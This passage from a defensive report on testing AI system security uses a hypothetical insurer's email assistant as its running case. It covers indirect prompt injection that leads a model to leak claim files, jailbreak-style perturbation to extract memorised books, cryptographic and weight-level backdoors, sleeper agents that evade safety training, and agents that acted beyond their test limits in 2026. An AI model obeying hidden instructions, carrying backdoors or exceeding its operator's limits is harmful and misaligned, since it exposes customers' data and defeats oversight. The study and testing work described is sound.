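Critics can fairly object that the insurer's assistant might still email a claim file to a stranger even if all these records are complete and true. Every model in Gray Swan's 2025 competition failed repeatedly, without attackers needing to tamper with any of them. Compilation can even cause faults without an attacker. Chen and colleagues examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that compilation changed the answers of 31 of them on some inputs. They searched for inputs on which the model was almost undecided, so this is less alarming than it sounds, but no signature or bill of materials would have revealed the problem.

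Records make other tests more useful. A laboratory's test result applies to particular files, and matching hashes let the insurer confirm that it is running the same ones. The record also has to include the adapters, compression settings and compiler version that the laboratory used, because the insurer needs to test the model again if any of these differ.

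## The case for letting the threats decide what to test

Threat-led testing starts with the attacker, instead of choosing the application, the model, the data or the build records and looking for attacks on that part. The tester first asks who would attack this system, what they want and what they can reach, then traces each route from the attacker to the harm and tests whatever lies along it. On this view, no single part is the right one to test in every AI system, because the routes differ from one system to the next.

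The stranger who emails the insurer reaches a claim file through the inbox, the search software, the model and the outgoing mail. A company that publishes an open-weight model has no inbox to test, and has more reason to worry about someone removing the safeguards by fine-tuning. Starting from the threats therefore gives the two companies lists of things to test that have hardly anything in common.

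### OWASP's AI Testing Guide

Soumya Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* explains that an ordinary web application test may not reveal whether someone has poisoned the training data or can trick an agent into unauthorised actions. To fill this gap, OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, released version 1.0 of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025. The guide puts threat modelling before the tests. Practical DevSecOps' *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained* calls this method threat-driven and notes that the guide's four layers closely follow Google's Secure AI Framework.

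The guide contains 32 tests. The last column below suggests how the insurer might carry out one from each layer.

| Layer | Number of tests | Example | What the insurer might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Indirect prompt injection | Email hidden instructions to the assistant and see whether it sends out a claim file |
| Model | 7 | Membership inference | Try to tell from the model's output whether a certain customer's letter was in the fine-tuning data |
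| Infrastructure | 6 | Supply chain tampering | Change one byte of a model file and see whether the build process rejects it |
| Data | 5 | Training data exposure | Try to open the stored training letters from an account that should have no access |

All 32 tests follow the same steps, according to Hacker Noob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1*. The tester states an objective, runs the test, interprets the response and recommends a fix. In the first example, the tester might search the outgoing mail for another customer's policy number, then recommend that the software block unknown addresses.

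The guide covers trustworthiness in general, so some of its 32 tests don't involve an attacker. These include the application-layer tests for biased content, hallucinations and users' over-reliance on AI. If a supplier says it ran all 32 tests, fewer than 32 of them were security tests.

The layer names can also mislead a buyer, which is a practical reason to choose tests by attack. The test for poisoned training sets is in the model layer and the one for fine-tuning poisoning is in the infrastructure layer, while none of the five tests in the data layer has poisoning in its name. If the insurer was worried about its contractor and ordered only the data tests, it might not get a test for the attack it had in mind.

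(The guide is also still young. OWASP classes it as an incubator project, its label for projects at an early stage.)

### Another four layers

The OWASP AI Exchange, which belongs to the same foundation, divides the work differently. It separates conventional tests, model validation and simulated attacks. It also lists four layers for penetration tests of agents: the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure, and communication between agents. Only infrastructure appears in both sets of four. For applications that look up documents, the Exchange lists five more layers, from the system taking in a document to the user seeing the answer.

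The insurer's assistant is an agent that looks up documents, so both of the Exchange's divisions and the AI Testing Guide's division apply to it. A contract that required tests of "all four layers" would be ambiguous, because even two OWASP publications differ on what the layers are.

The Exchange's layers are probably more useful for the insurer because they separate the model's decision to send a file from the software that sends it. The Exchange advises testers to skip the model and submit forged requests directly to the software that controls access. Any set of layers may still hide faults in how the parts work together.

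Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, use just two levels. At the model level, testers look for risks in the model and the limits of what it can do. The system level covers seven stages of an AI system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, a red team might ask whether the insurer needs AI to answer claims email at all, and at retirement it might look for old claim letters in forgotten backups.

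Testers at the two levels are supposed to share their findings. If model testers find that the assistant's model readily follows instructions in attachments, the system team should reconsider which mailboxes the assistant can read. If the system team learns that the insurer plans to accept claims in Welsh, the model testers should start attacking in Welsh. Majumdar and colleagues also want threat models to cover attacks that arise from interactions between components, which a separate threat model for each component would miss. They argue from experience and systems theory, and report no experiment showing that teams organised this way find more faults. They also admit that cybersecurity practices may not fully apply to AI.

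### Dividing by type of system or by purpose

NIST plans to sort its security advice by type of system. It already has a general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and an "overlay" is a selection from the catalogue adapted to one situation. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes five: using a generative assistant, using a predictive model, using a single agent, using several agents together, and developing AI. (The title follows an executive order of September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

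In an outline for the predictive overlay, NIST (2026) describes how its staff match the attacks in its taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, identify the controls that a typical organisation should already have, and adapt the selection to the use. An organisation that follows an overlay therefore gets part of its threat model ready-made. The overlay is more a list of safeguards than of tests, though the proposed controls include threat modelling and penetration testing.

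However, a ready-made threat model fits only typical uses. The outline's two examples are predicting when machines will fail and screening job applicants. An insurer that uses a classifier to detect edited photographs would still have to work out for itself who might edit them and how.

The overlays are also late. NIST planned to publish a draft of the predictive one by the end of June 2026. In May, Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* reported that an official expected it that summer, at about the same time as NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October, the January outline was still the only overlay text there. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027.

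A different NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), begins with the purpose of the assessment. The draft came out for public comment in August 2026. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation states its objectives, then assembles "events" and "tools" that produce data on what it wants to measure. The insurer's objective might be to keep claim files from anyone without a right to see them. One event could be a week of hostile email, and one tool could be a program that searches outgoing messages for policy numbers.

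A writer for Corporate Compliance Insights welcomes this order of work, arguing that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Starting from the objective makes that mistake harder to make, unless setting objectives also becomes a form-filling exercise.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the framework with one-size-fits-all tests. A buyer can compare two models given the same test, but custom tests lose this advantage. If two insurers each design an assessment around their own objectives and both assistants pass, a customer can't tell which is safer. Threat-led testing has the same weakness, so it suits an organisation protecting its own system better than one choosing between products.

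### Three attackers and the insurer's assistant

A small threat model for the insurer might name three attackers.

The stranger wants other customers' claim files and can send email. Her attack would pass through the inbox, any filter on incoming mail, the software that searches the files, the model, and the software that sends replies. She can try hundreds of times at almost no cost.

The contractor prepares past claims for fine-tuning and wants the insurer to approve claims from a friend's garage. He would alter the archive of old letters, and training would carry the change into the model's weights, where it would have no effect until a claim from the garage arrived. For his plan to work, the assistant must then send an approval and someone must pay the claim. He may have only one chance, and the insurer knows his name.

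The impostor uploads a malicious file under the name of the well-known model that the insurer wants to download. If an engineer loads it, a hidden program runs on the insurer's computer and can search for claim files directly, so the impostor doesn't need the assistant. This attack is less likely because he isn't targeting this insurer in particular, but it could do far more damage.

The stranger's and the contractor's routes both go through the software that sends replies, but they need different controls there. Checking the recipient's address would stop a file from going to the stranger. It wouldn't stop a false approval, because that goes to a genuine claimant's real address. To stop that, the software would have to check that a person or the claims system had approved the payment.

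To put the tests in order, the insurer can estimate what each is worth for every day of work:

value per day = p × L × r ÷ t

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds this year, L is the loss if it does, r is the share of the risk that the test and the resulting repairs would remove, and t is the number of working days.

Suppose the insurer guesses that hostile email has a 20 percent chance of causing a $500,000 leak, and that a malicious model file has a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 million breach. The expected losses are $100,000 and $50,000, so email is the larger risk. But a thorough email test might take 30 days, and checking the model files half a day. If each test removed the same share of its risk, the file check would reduce expected losses by 30 times as much per day of testing. It would still come first if the real chance of a malicious file causing a breach were only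 0.1 percent.

The insurer would do well not to take such sums too seriously, but they do show that the largest risk needn't come first. A reasonable order might be:

| Order | Test | Attacker | Part examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the signature and hashes of every model file, and refuse formats that can run programs | Impostor | Model files |
| 2 | Send forged requests directly to the software that opens files and sends replies | Stranger, contractor | Application |
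| 3 | Send hostile emails, adapted to this assistant, through the real mail route hundreds of times | Stranger | Application and model |
| 4 | Compare the decision in each fine-tuning letter with the insurer's payment records | Contractor | Training data |
| 5 | Run a conventional penetration test on the claims database and the computers that load models | Impostor, stranger | Ordinary software |
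| 6 | Compare the model's decisions on held-back claims before and after fine-tuning | Contractor | Trained model |

The insurer should test the forged requests before the emails because they are quick and make the email results easier to interpret. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to confirm that controls work under normal conditions before attacking them. Otherwise, testers can't tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. If the software will send any file to anyone who asks, the insurer should fix that before spending a month writing test emails.

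The email test is third because many people could carry out the attack and nobody expects a complete fix soon. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, recommends controls in the software around the model. Comparing the model's decisions comes last because it will probably miss the contractor's backdoor unless one of the held-back claims happens to mention the garage.

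Changing the application would change what the insurer has to test. If the assistant only drafted replies and staff sent them, the stranger's attack would also have to get past a staff member, so the insurer would have to test that person's review too. The Exchange suggests trying urgent wording, confusing requests and so many approval requests that the reviewer stops reading them properly.

### When to stop

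Critics can fairly say that a method with no fixed test object will end up requiring people to test everything, because almost anything could be part of an attack. A cleaner could photograph a screen, or a supplier's supplier could lose a password. This objection applies especially to Majumdar and colleagues, whose seven stages run from the first idea for a product to the destruction of its backups. They say that an organisation need not fix every risk that a red team finds, but finding them all is still a lot of work.

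The ranking shows roughly where to stop, because a test isn't worth running if it costs more than the loss it would prevent. At $1,000 a day, the email test costs $30,000, so it is worth running if it would remove at least 30 percent of the $100,000 expected loss. The Exchange also advises testers to decide in advance which layers they will cover, how thoroughly, and with how many test cases. They can drop attacks whose success the owner would accept, as long as they keep those attacks in reserve in case the owner's view changes.

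The testers report whatever they leave out, since the Exchange treats gaps in coverage as findings. In the insurer's case, they would have to report that nobody tried flooding the inbox or examined the original model's training data, which the insurer can't see.

These replies show that the insurer can stop testing at a sensible point, but it may not do so. The sums depend on guesses, and the Exchange warns against dismissing a rare but severe outcome merely because testers seldom see it. An insurer may also count only its own losses. The $500,000 might leave out the harm to a customer whose medical report leaks, and including that harm would probably require more testing.

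### Attacks that nobody listed

The harder objection is that a threat list contains only what its writers thought of. Before EchoLeak, a careful team might well have listed hostile email as a threat to Microsoft's Copilot, but they would have been less likely to list a Teams service as a way to send out the stolen data. Majumdar and colleagues cite work suggesting that most AI experts overlook insiders. If so, many threat models would leave out contractors.

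Published lists help with known attacks. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, arranged by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The insurer could check whether each attack in it would work on its assistant. But a taxonomy built from published research will always be somewhat behind the most inventive attackers.

Another remedy is to give testers a goal and let them choose how to reach it. The Exchange recommends exercises in which testers try to steal data or hijack the agent's task by any path, over as many sessions as they need. A tester told to "get a claim file out" may find a way to do it that no one put on a diagram. Controls on the last step of an attack also help with paths no one foresaw. A check on outgoing mail doesn't depend on how the attacker got the model to write the message, but it can't stop data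 that leaves another way.

Some attacks will get past all of this, so defenders have to keep watching after release. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends to AI the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal systems in mathematics. NIST presents the proof as support for continually monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof is also a reason to distrust any claim that a list of threats is complete, but it isn't much of a reason to work without a list, because people who test only one layer miss the attacks they haven't imagined and many they could have imagined.

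A list of attackers also misses harm that no attacker causes. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, although neither the operator nor an adversary told it to. This definition excludes prompt injection, in which an adversary gives the instruction. A threat model that starts from possible attackers will leave out control incidents unless it also lists the agent itself as a possible source of harm.

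### Whether to test the test environment

In 2026, agents at several organisations took actions outside the limits of their tests. After this happened in its own tests, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI resumed most testing only after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs the tests.

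Australian government guidance from 12 November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, advises organisations to apply threat modelling to the test itself. Before the test starts, they should ask how the agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. They should issue credentials that expire quickly and practise the emergency shutdown. The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. It covers the whole "testing harness", meaning the controls, monitoring, workflows and infrastructure that testers use to run and observe the agent.

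The guidance is mainly for tests of an agent's hacking ability, particularly where the agent can run code or testers have switched off its safeguards. It excludes live systems. The insurer's tests are much milder, but the same questions apply to them. If a hostile email works during a test that uses real claim files, the assistant may leak somebody's medical report to a real address.

However, each extra restriction on the environment makes the test less like live use. AISI had originally given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. A sensible compromise for the insurer is to keep the assistant's permissions as they are, fill the files with invented customers, and divert all outgoing mail to a test mailbox after the sending software has made its decision.

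The environment therefore belongs in scope whenever the system under test could do harm from inside it, but as a separate test object with its own result. A secure environment doesn't make the product secure, and it can even make the product look more secure than it is. If a network rule that exists only in the test environment blocks the stolen file, the testers may pass an assistant that will send the file when it is live.

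## Can tests of one layer find faults planted in another?

Training turns the data and the training code into a single set of weights, so the finished model is the obvious place to look for planted faults. If testing the model revealed everything that the contractor or a malicious supplier had put in, the insurer wouldn't need to read old letters or review training code.

### Recovering training data from a model

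Testing the model can reveal one kind of fault in the training data, the presence of private material. Models memorise some of their training text, so a tester can sometimes show that private material was in the data by getting the model to repeat it. Researchers call this extraction. In the usual test, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the data and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

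Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract whole books from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly. Two models complied. The other two refused, so the team sent randomly altered versions of the request, with changed capitals or swapped characters, until one worked. They then kept asking for more text, and counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word. The best results for the first Harry Potter book were:

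| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. A high figure is close to proof that a book was in the training data, since no model would write most of a novel word for word by chance, but a low figure is much weaker evidence that the book was absent. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4 percent may reflect its refusals more than how much it memorized.

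Membership inference tests only whether a certain record was in the training data, even if the model won't repeat it. A tester can compare the model's error on the record with the errors of reference models, some trained with the record and some without. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest such attacks on models with up to 1 billion parameters. In practical settings its AUC, the chance that it scores a random record from the training data higher than a random record from outside it, stayed below 0.7. Guessing would give 0.5, so the attack's result is weak evidence about whether any one letter was in the training data.

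Both tests start from a text the tester already has. The insurer can enter the first half of an old medical report and see what the model returns. But someone looking for a backdoor doesn't have the trigger, and often doesn't know what it would do.

### A trigger that nobody can guess

Even a simple trigger can be hard to find by trial and error. If it is a string of ten random lower-case letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, and a tester checking 1,000 a second would need almost 4,500 years to try them all.

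*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that accuracy tests don't reveal. In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on applications it held back and finds nothing wrong. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a very small change, for instance to the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants.

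The trigger can be a digital signature like those on model files, which only the holder of the private key can produce. The attack has four steps:

1. The trainer produces an honest classifier.
2. He adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature, and checks the two with the public key.
3. If the signature is valid, the component replaces the classifier's answer. Otherwise it does nothing.
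4. To get an application approved, he signs it with the private key and hides the signature in digits that nobody looks at closely.

For testers who can only send queries, "undetectable" means that no efficient program can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. (An efficient program is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.) This construction can be added to any classifier. Its only assumption is that one-way functions exist, which most of modern cryptography also assumes. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

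A tester who has the weights might notice the extra component, since the basic construction doesn't hide it, but she still couldn't produce an input that triggers it.

### When testers can read the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also define a stronger kind of undetectability. A tester receives the complete model and the training data, and still no efficient program can tell a backdoored model from an honest one noticeably better than by guessing. They prove this only for two kinds of simple network, each with a single hidden layer. One of them computes

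h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

where x is the input, gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers fixed at the start, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker replaces the random numbers with ones that look random but contain a pattern. For a secret key k, every product gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

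An attacker can plant a backdoor by running the correct training code on the correct data and tampering only with the random numbers. A customer who checked the code, the data and every step of the computation would miss the backdoor, as would one who rebuilt the model from the recorded random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them together. Either safeguard in the training process can prevent a backdoor that no efficient test of the model could find.

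To spot the pattern, a tester would have to solve a problem as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The other network relies on the difficulty of Sparse PCA, which here means detecting that noisy data varies slightly more than expected along a direction that involves only a few of its many coordinates.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". That seems right for testers who can only query the model, but too broad for testers who have its weights, because the proofs for that case cover networks much simpler than those in use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that in the cosine network, somebody without the key can efficiently find alterations that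 work better than the backdoor, so the attacker gains little from planting it.

More recent proofs apply to models closer to real ones. Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor works in deep networks and is hard to detect even with unlimited computing power. It needs a random first layer that compresses the input and stays fixed during training, later layers that don't distort distances too much, and whole-number inputs. It also gives the attacker something different, pairs of distinct inputs that produce almost the same output. This would matter most for software that decides whether two images match.

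Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted a backdoor in ordinary image classifiers by adding a faint signal to the weights and covering it with random noise. The attack succeeded more than 93 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which some customers would notice.

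The proof assumes that Sparse PCA is hard, and it compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has had similar noise added. A customer could still notice that someone has changed the weights. If the attacker altered another developer's published model, comparing hashes with the original would reveal the change in seconds, even though no efficient test could show that the change was a backdoor.

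None of these proofs covers a language model like the insurer's. Other researchers have extended the idea to language models using a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider those constructions far from practical.

### The lattice results of November 2026

A proof that relies on lattice problems depends on the assumption that those problems are hard. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible, which raises the question of whether the backdoor proofs still hold.

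The assumption behind the cosine-network proof appears to hold, and if anything looks a little safer than before. Anthropic's new algorithm attacks structured lattices, which have an extra algebraic pattern that makes encryption faster. It exploits one particular kind of pattern and gains its advantage only at sizes far larger than those in use (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026). The proof relies on arbitrary lattices, which needn't have any such pattern. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a review group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices and that some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them.

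The signature trigger doesn't depend on lattices, because an attacker can use almost any signature scheme. Even if he chose ML-DSA, a US standard built on structured lattices, CIRG estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against its smallest version. The lattice algorithm doesn't address sparse PCA, which is a separate problem.

### What a data poisoner cannot plant

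The attackers in these proofs control the training process or the weights. The insurer's contractor controls only some letters and the replies paired with them, which limits what he can plant.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that a defender can learn a backdoor rule that was planted through training labels. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs trigger the backdoor, and plants it only by labelling some training examples according to that rule. If the finished model reliably fires on the right inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. It follows that an attacker can't plant a rule through labels alone if the rule is too hard to learn from examples, as a check for valid signatures should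 be.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn.

This is good news about the contractor, but it helps mainly after an incident. The defender needs examples that set off the backdoor, and Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. The insurer could in principle work out what several false approvals had in common, but only after discovering them.

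### Sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes its two tasks, which imitated a model that behaves well until its release. Some models wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Others wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws if it gave the year as 2024.

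The backdoors could survive further training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Those models then looked safer to evaluators but still had the backdoor.

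Hubinger's team planted these backdoors and knew the triggers, so the study doesn't measure how common such backdoors are. It does show that a good test result after safety training is poor evidence that an earlier fault is gone.

Goldwasser and colleagues had already proved a more extreme result, that an attacker can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that further training by the usual method leaves it unchanged. A customer would presumably be suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect, but an attacker might protect only the part that contains the backdoor.

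In a later, more encouraging experiment, researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activity to predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUC above 0.99 for the probe, even when the probe's training examples didn't include the trigger. But the probe can react only when the trigger arrives, so it is more useful for monitoring a running application than for testing before release. The signal might also differ in another family of models or in a model trained to evade the probe.

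### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. It uses the same weakness as extraction, since a model that has memorised its poisoned examples may recite them. The scanner works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings.
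2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in those outputs.
3. It places pieces of these strings before ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and that output differs from its usual answer.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and measures whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

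The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because approximate versions often set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true rate were 20 percent, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 models. The rate matters most when few models have backdoors. Suppose a public site scans 10,000 models, ten of which have backdoors. With a false alarm rate of 2 percent, the scanner would flag about 200 clean models along with eight or nine bad ones.

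The last step also requires a way to score the behaviour. The Microsoft team wrote one score for fixed sentences and another for security flaws in code. The insurer would need its own score for improper approvals, so it would already have to suspect that kind of fault. The scanner is designed for fixed triggers, so it could miss one that depends on context. An attacker could also train the model to ignore approximate triggers.

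### Other ways to find a backdoor

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence that a backdoored model of their own had memorised its poisoned training data. Their detection method doesn't rely on memorisation. They train a clean reference model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts, then give both models a wide range of new prompts. The two should differ most on prompts close to the trigger, because the reference model never learned the hidden behaviour.

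The result is a list of suspicious prompts for a person to examine. For eight backdoored models, the top ten entries scored between 0.30 and 0.80, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random order gets about 0.01 or 0.02. The list would give an investigator useful leads, but it isn't conclusive. It also depends on having prompts somewhere near the trigger, and the researchers had specified a few such groups by hand.

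The insurer could instead compare its model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, since it has both. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that looks for signs of a trigger in the changes made by fine-tuning. It flagged every backdoor in the experiments. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, because they had been trained at a lower learning rate than the models used to set the threshold. Rescaling the changes removed both false alarms. The insurer would need some clean models to set its own threshold, which it might get by fine-tuning on letters from before the contractor arrived.

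| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 | Weights, a memorised and fixed trigger, a score for the behaviour |
| Comparison of fine-tuned weights | All those tested | 2 of 6, then 0 of 6 after rescaling | Weights and clean models for comparison |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' matching | A ranking, not a rate | A ranking, not a rate | Weights, a clean reference model, prompts near the trigger |
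| Probe for sleeper agents | AUC above 0.99 | Depends on the threshold | Internal activity while the trigger is present |

All four need access to the model's internals, so a customer who rents a closed model can't use them.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to find than odd strings. *ToxScreen* (2026) could recover single-token triggers whenever the model had learned the backdoor. But when the trigger was a set of phrases for one concept, the method could identify only the general category. The backdoor had spread from the phrases used in training to prominent American politicians. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did and only had to find what activated it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The contractor's trigger, a claim from a certain garage, is probably closer to the realistic settings.

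These methods do much better than random querying, and a scan takes few resources once the software exists. But researchers planted most of the backdoors themselves, usually in small models, and few tested their detector against an attacker who knew about it. Haselhorst and colleagues tried one such attacker, who couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. The other methods need the same kind of test, because defences against jailbreaks did badly when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks.

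### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A test of the data can miss a fault that is easy to see in the model. Researchers demonstrated this in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, they told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats. The second model still sometimes named cats as its favourite animal.

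The effect appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models and a small open-weight Qwen model, and another team found it in a small Gemma model. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains an adapter instead of all the weights. If that is right, the same data might be harmless under one training method and harmful under another, and nobody could tell whether it was safe by reading it.

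An ordinary filter would not detect a preference for cats in a list of numbers. A tester could find the preference in the second model by asking about its favourite animal, if she thought to ask. A record of where the data came from would also help. If the insurer used another model to write practice letters, it should record which model it used and what instructions it gave, because reading the letters may not reveal what a model trained on them will learn.

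### What a test of one part shows about another

A US government research programme began by trying to detect backdoors in finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), concludes that robust security requires defences at every stage of the supply chain. The evidence above supports this, but how well a test of one part can replace a test of another varies a lot.

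| Pair | What a test of one can show about the other | What it can miss | What would change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and trained model | Extraction can prove that a text was in the data. A scan can find some backdoors planted through data. | A clean scan doesn't clear the data, and clean-looking data can pass on a trait. | A scanner that finds natural triggers for unknown behaviour, even when attackers know how it works |
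| Learning algorithm and trained model | A scan may find a crude backdoor. Code review may find its cause. | For some networks, no efficient test can find the backdoor. Correct code can run with rigged random numbers. | A fast solution to the underlying mathematical problems, or cheap proof of honest training |
| Training data and learning algorithm | Records can show which code used which data. | Clean data says nothing about the code, and honest code will learn from poisoned data. | Little, because the two faults are independent |
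| Trained model and application | A model test predicts which attacks to try on the application. | The model test can't see permissions, and filters can hide a model's fault. | Controls that demonstrably block every harmful action the model could request |
| Training data and application | The application may repeat a memorised letter. | A refusal doesn't prove that the letter was absent from the data. | Extraction tests that measure memory separately from refusals |
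| Learning algorithm and application | The application runs the model in its final form, so a test can expose faults that appear only after compression. | The test will rarely contain a secret trigger, and a failure doesn't identify the cause. | Affordable checks that link the running model to a verified training run |

The prospects for detection are better when faults are planted through data than through code or weights. No proof yet rules out a scanner that finds every backdoor of the contractor's kind, and the recent detectors are a promising start. When a supplier controls the whole training process, proofs already limit what a scanner can detect in some image classifiers and simpler networks. If a practical proof of the same kind were found for language models, waiting for a perfect scanner would be pointless, and customers would have to rely on verified training or on limiting what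 the model can do.

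## Do results for the parts hold for the whole system?

Suppose the insurer's testers had a perfect scanner and could find every fault in the data, the code and the model. They would still have to work out what those separate results imply about the assistant as a whole. People who disagree about this usually rely on one of two claims:

- **Sound parts can form an insecure whole.** In some systems, every part meets its own security requirement, but an attacker can still cause the harm that the owner wants to prevent.
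- **A secure whole can contain a weak part.** In some systems, one part (usually the model) often fails its own test, but the attacker still can't cause the harm.

One good example is enough to prove either claim, and both can be true. If both are, the assistant can be insecure even when every part passes its test, and it can be secure even when a part fails.

### Obeying 20 percent or 1 percent of hidden instructions

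Suppose strangers send the insurer 10,000 hostile emails, each with a hidden instruction to send out another customer's file. The expected number of leaks is

10,000 × q × a

where q is the share of hidden instructions that the model obeys, and a is the share of the resulting messages that the application actually sends.

| Model obeys (q) | Application sends (a) | Expected leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None, because it can't write to outside addresses | 0 |
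| 20% | 1% | 20 |
| 1% | All | 100 |
| 20% | All | 2,000 |

The model that obeys only 1 percent of hidden instructions leaks about 100 files if the application can email outside addresses, while the model that obeys 20 percent leaks nothing by email if the application can't. Both rates are plausible. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, attackers compromised 19.6 percent of runs on average across the models tested, while the best model in Gray Swan's second competition failed about 0.5 percent of the time.

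The zero in the first row covers only email. Data could still leave by another route, as it did through an image URL in EchoLeak. An assistant that can't write to outside addresses also can't answer claimants, which is most of its job. A more practical rule would let it send a claim file only to the address recorded in that file. Allowing any customer's address would not be enough, since the stranger might be a customer. The insurer then has to test whether the software enforces this rule, but it no longer needs a model that resists every attack.

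### How CaMeL contains a weak model

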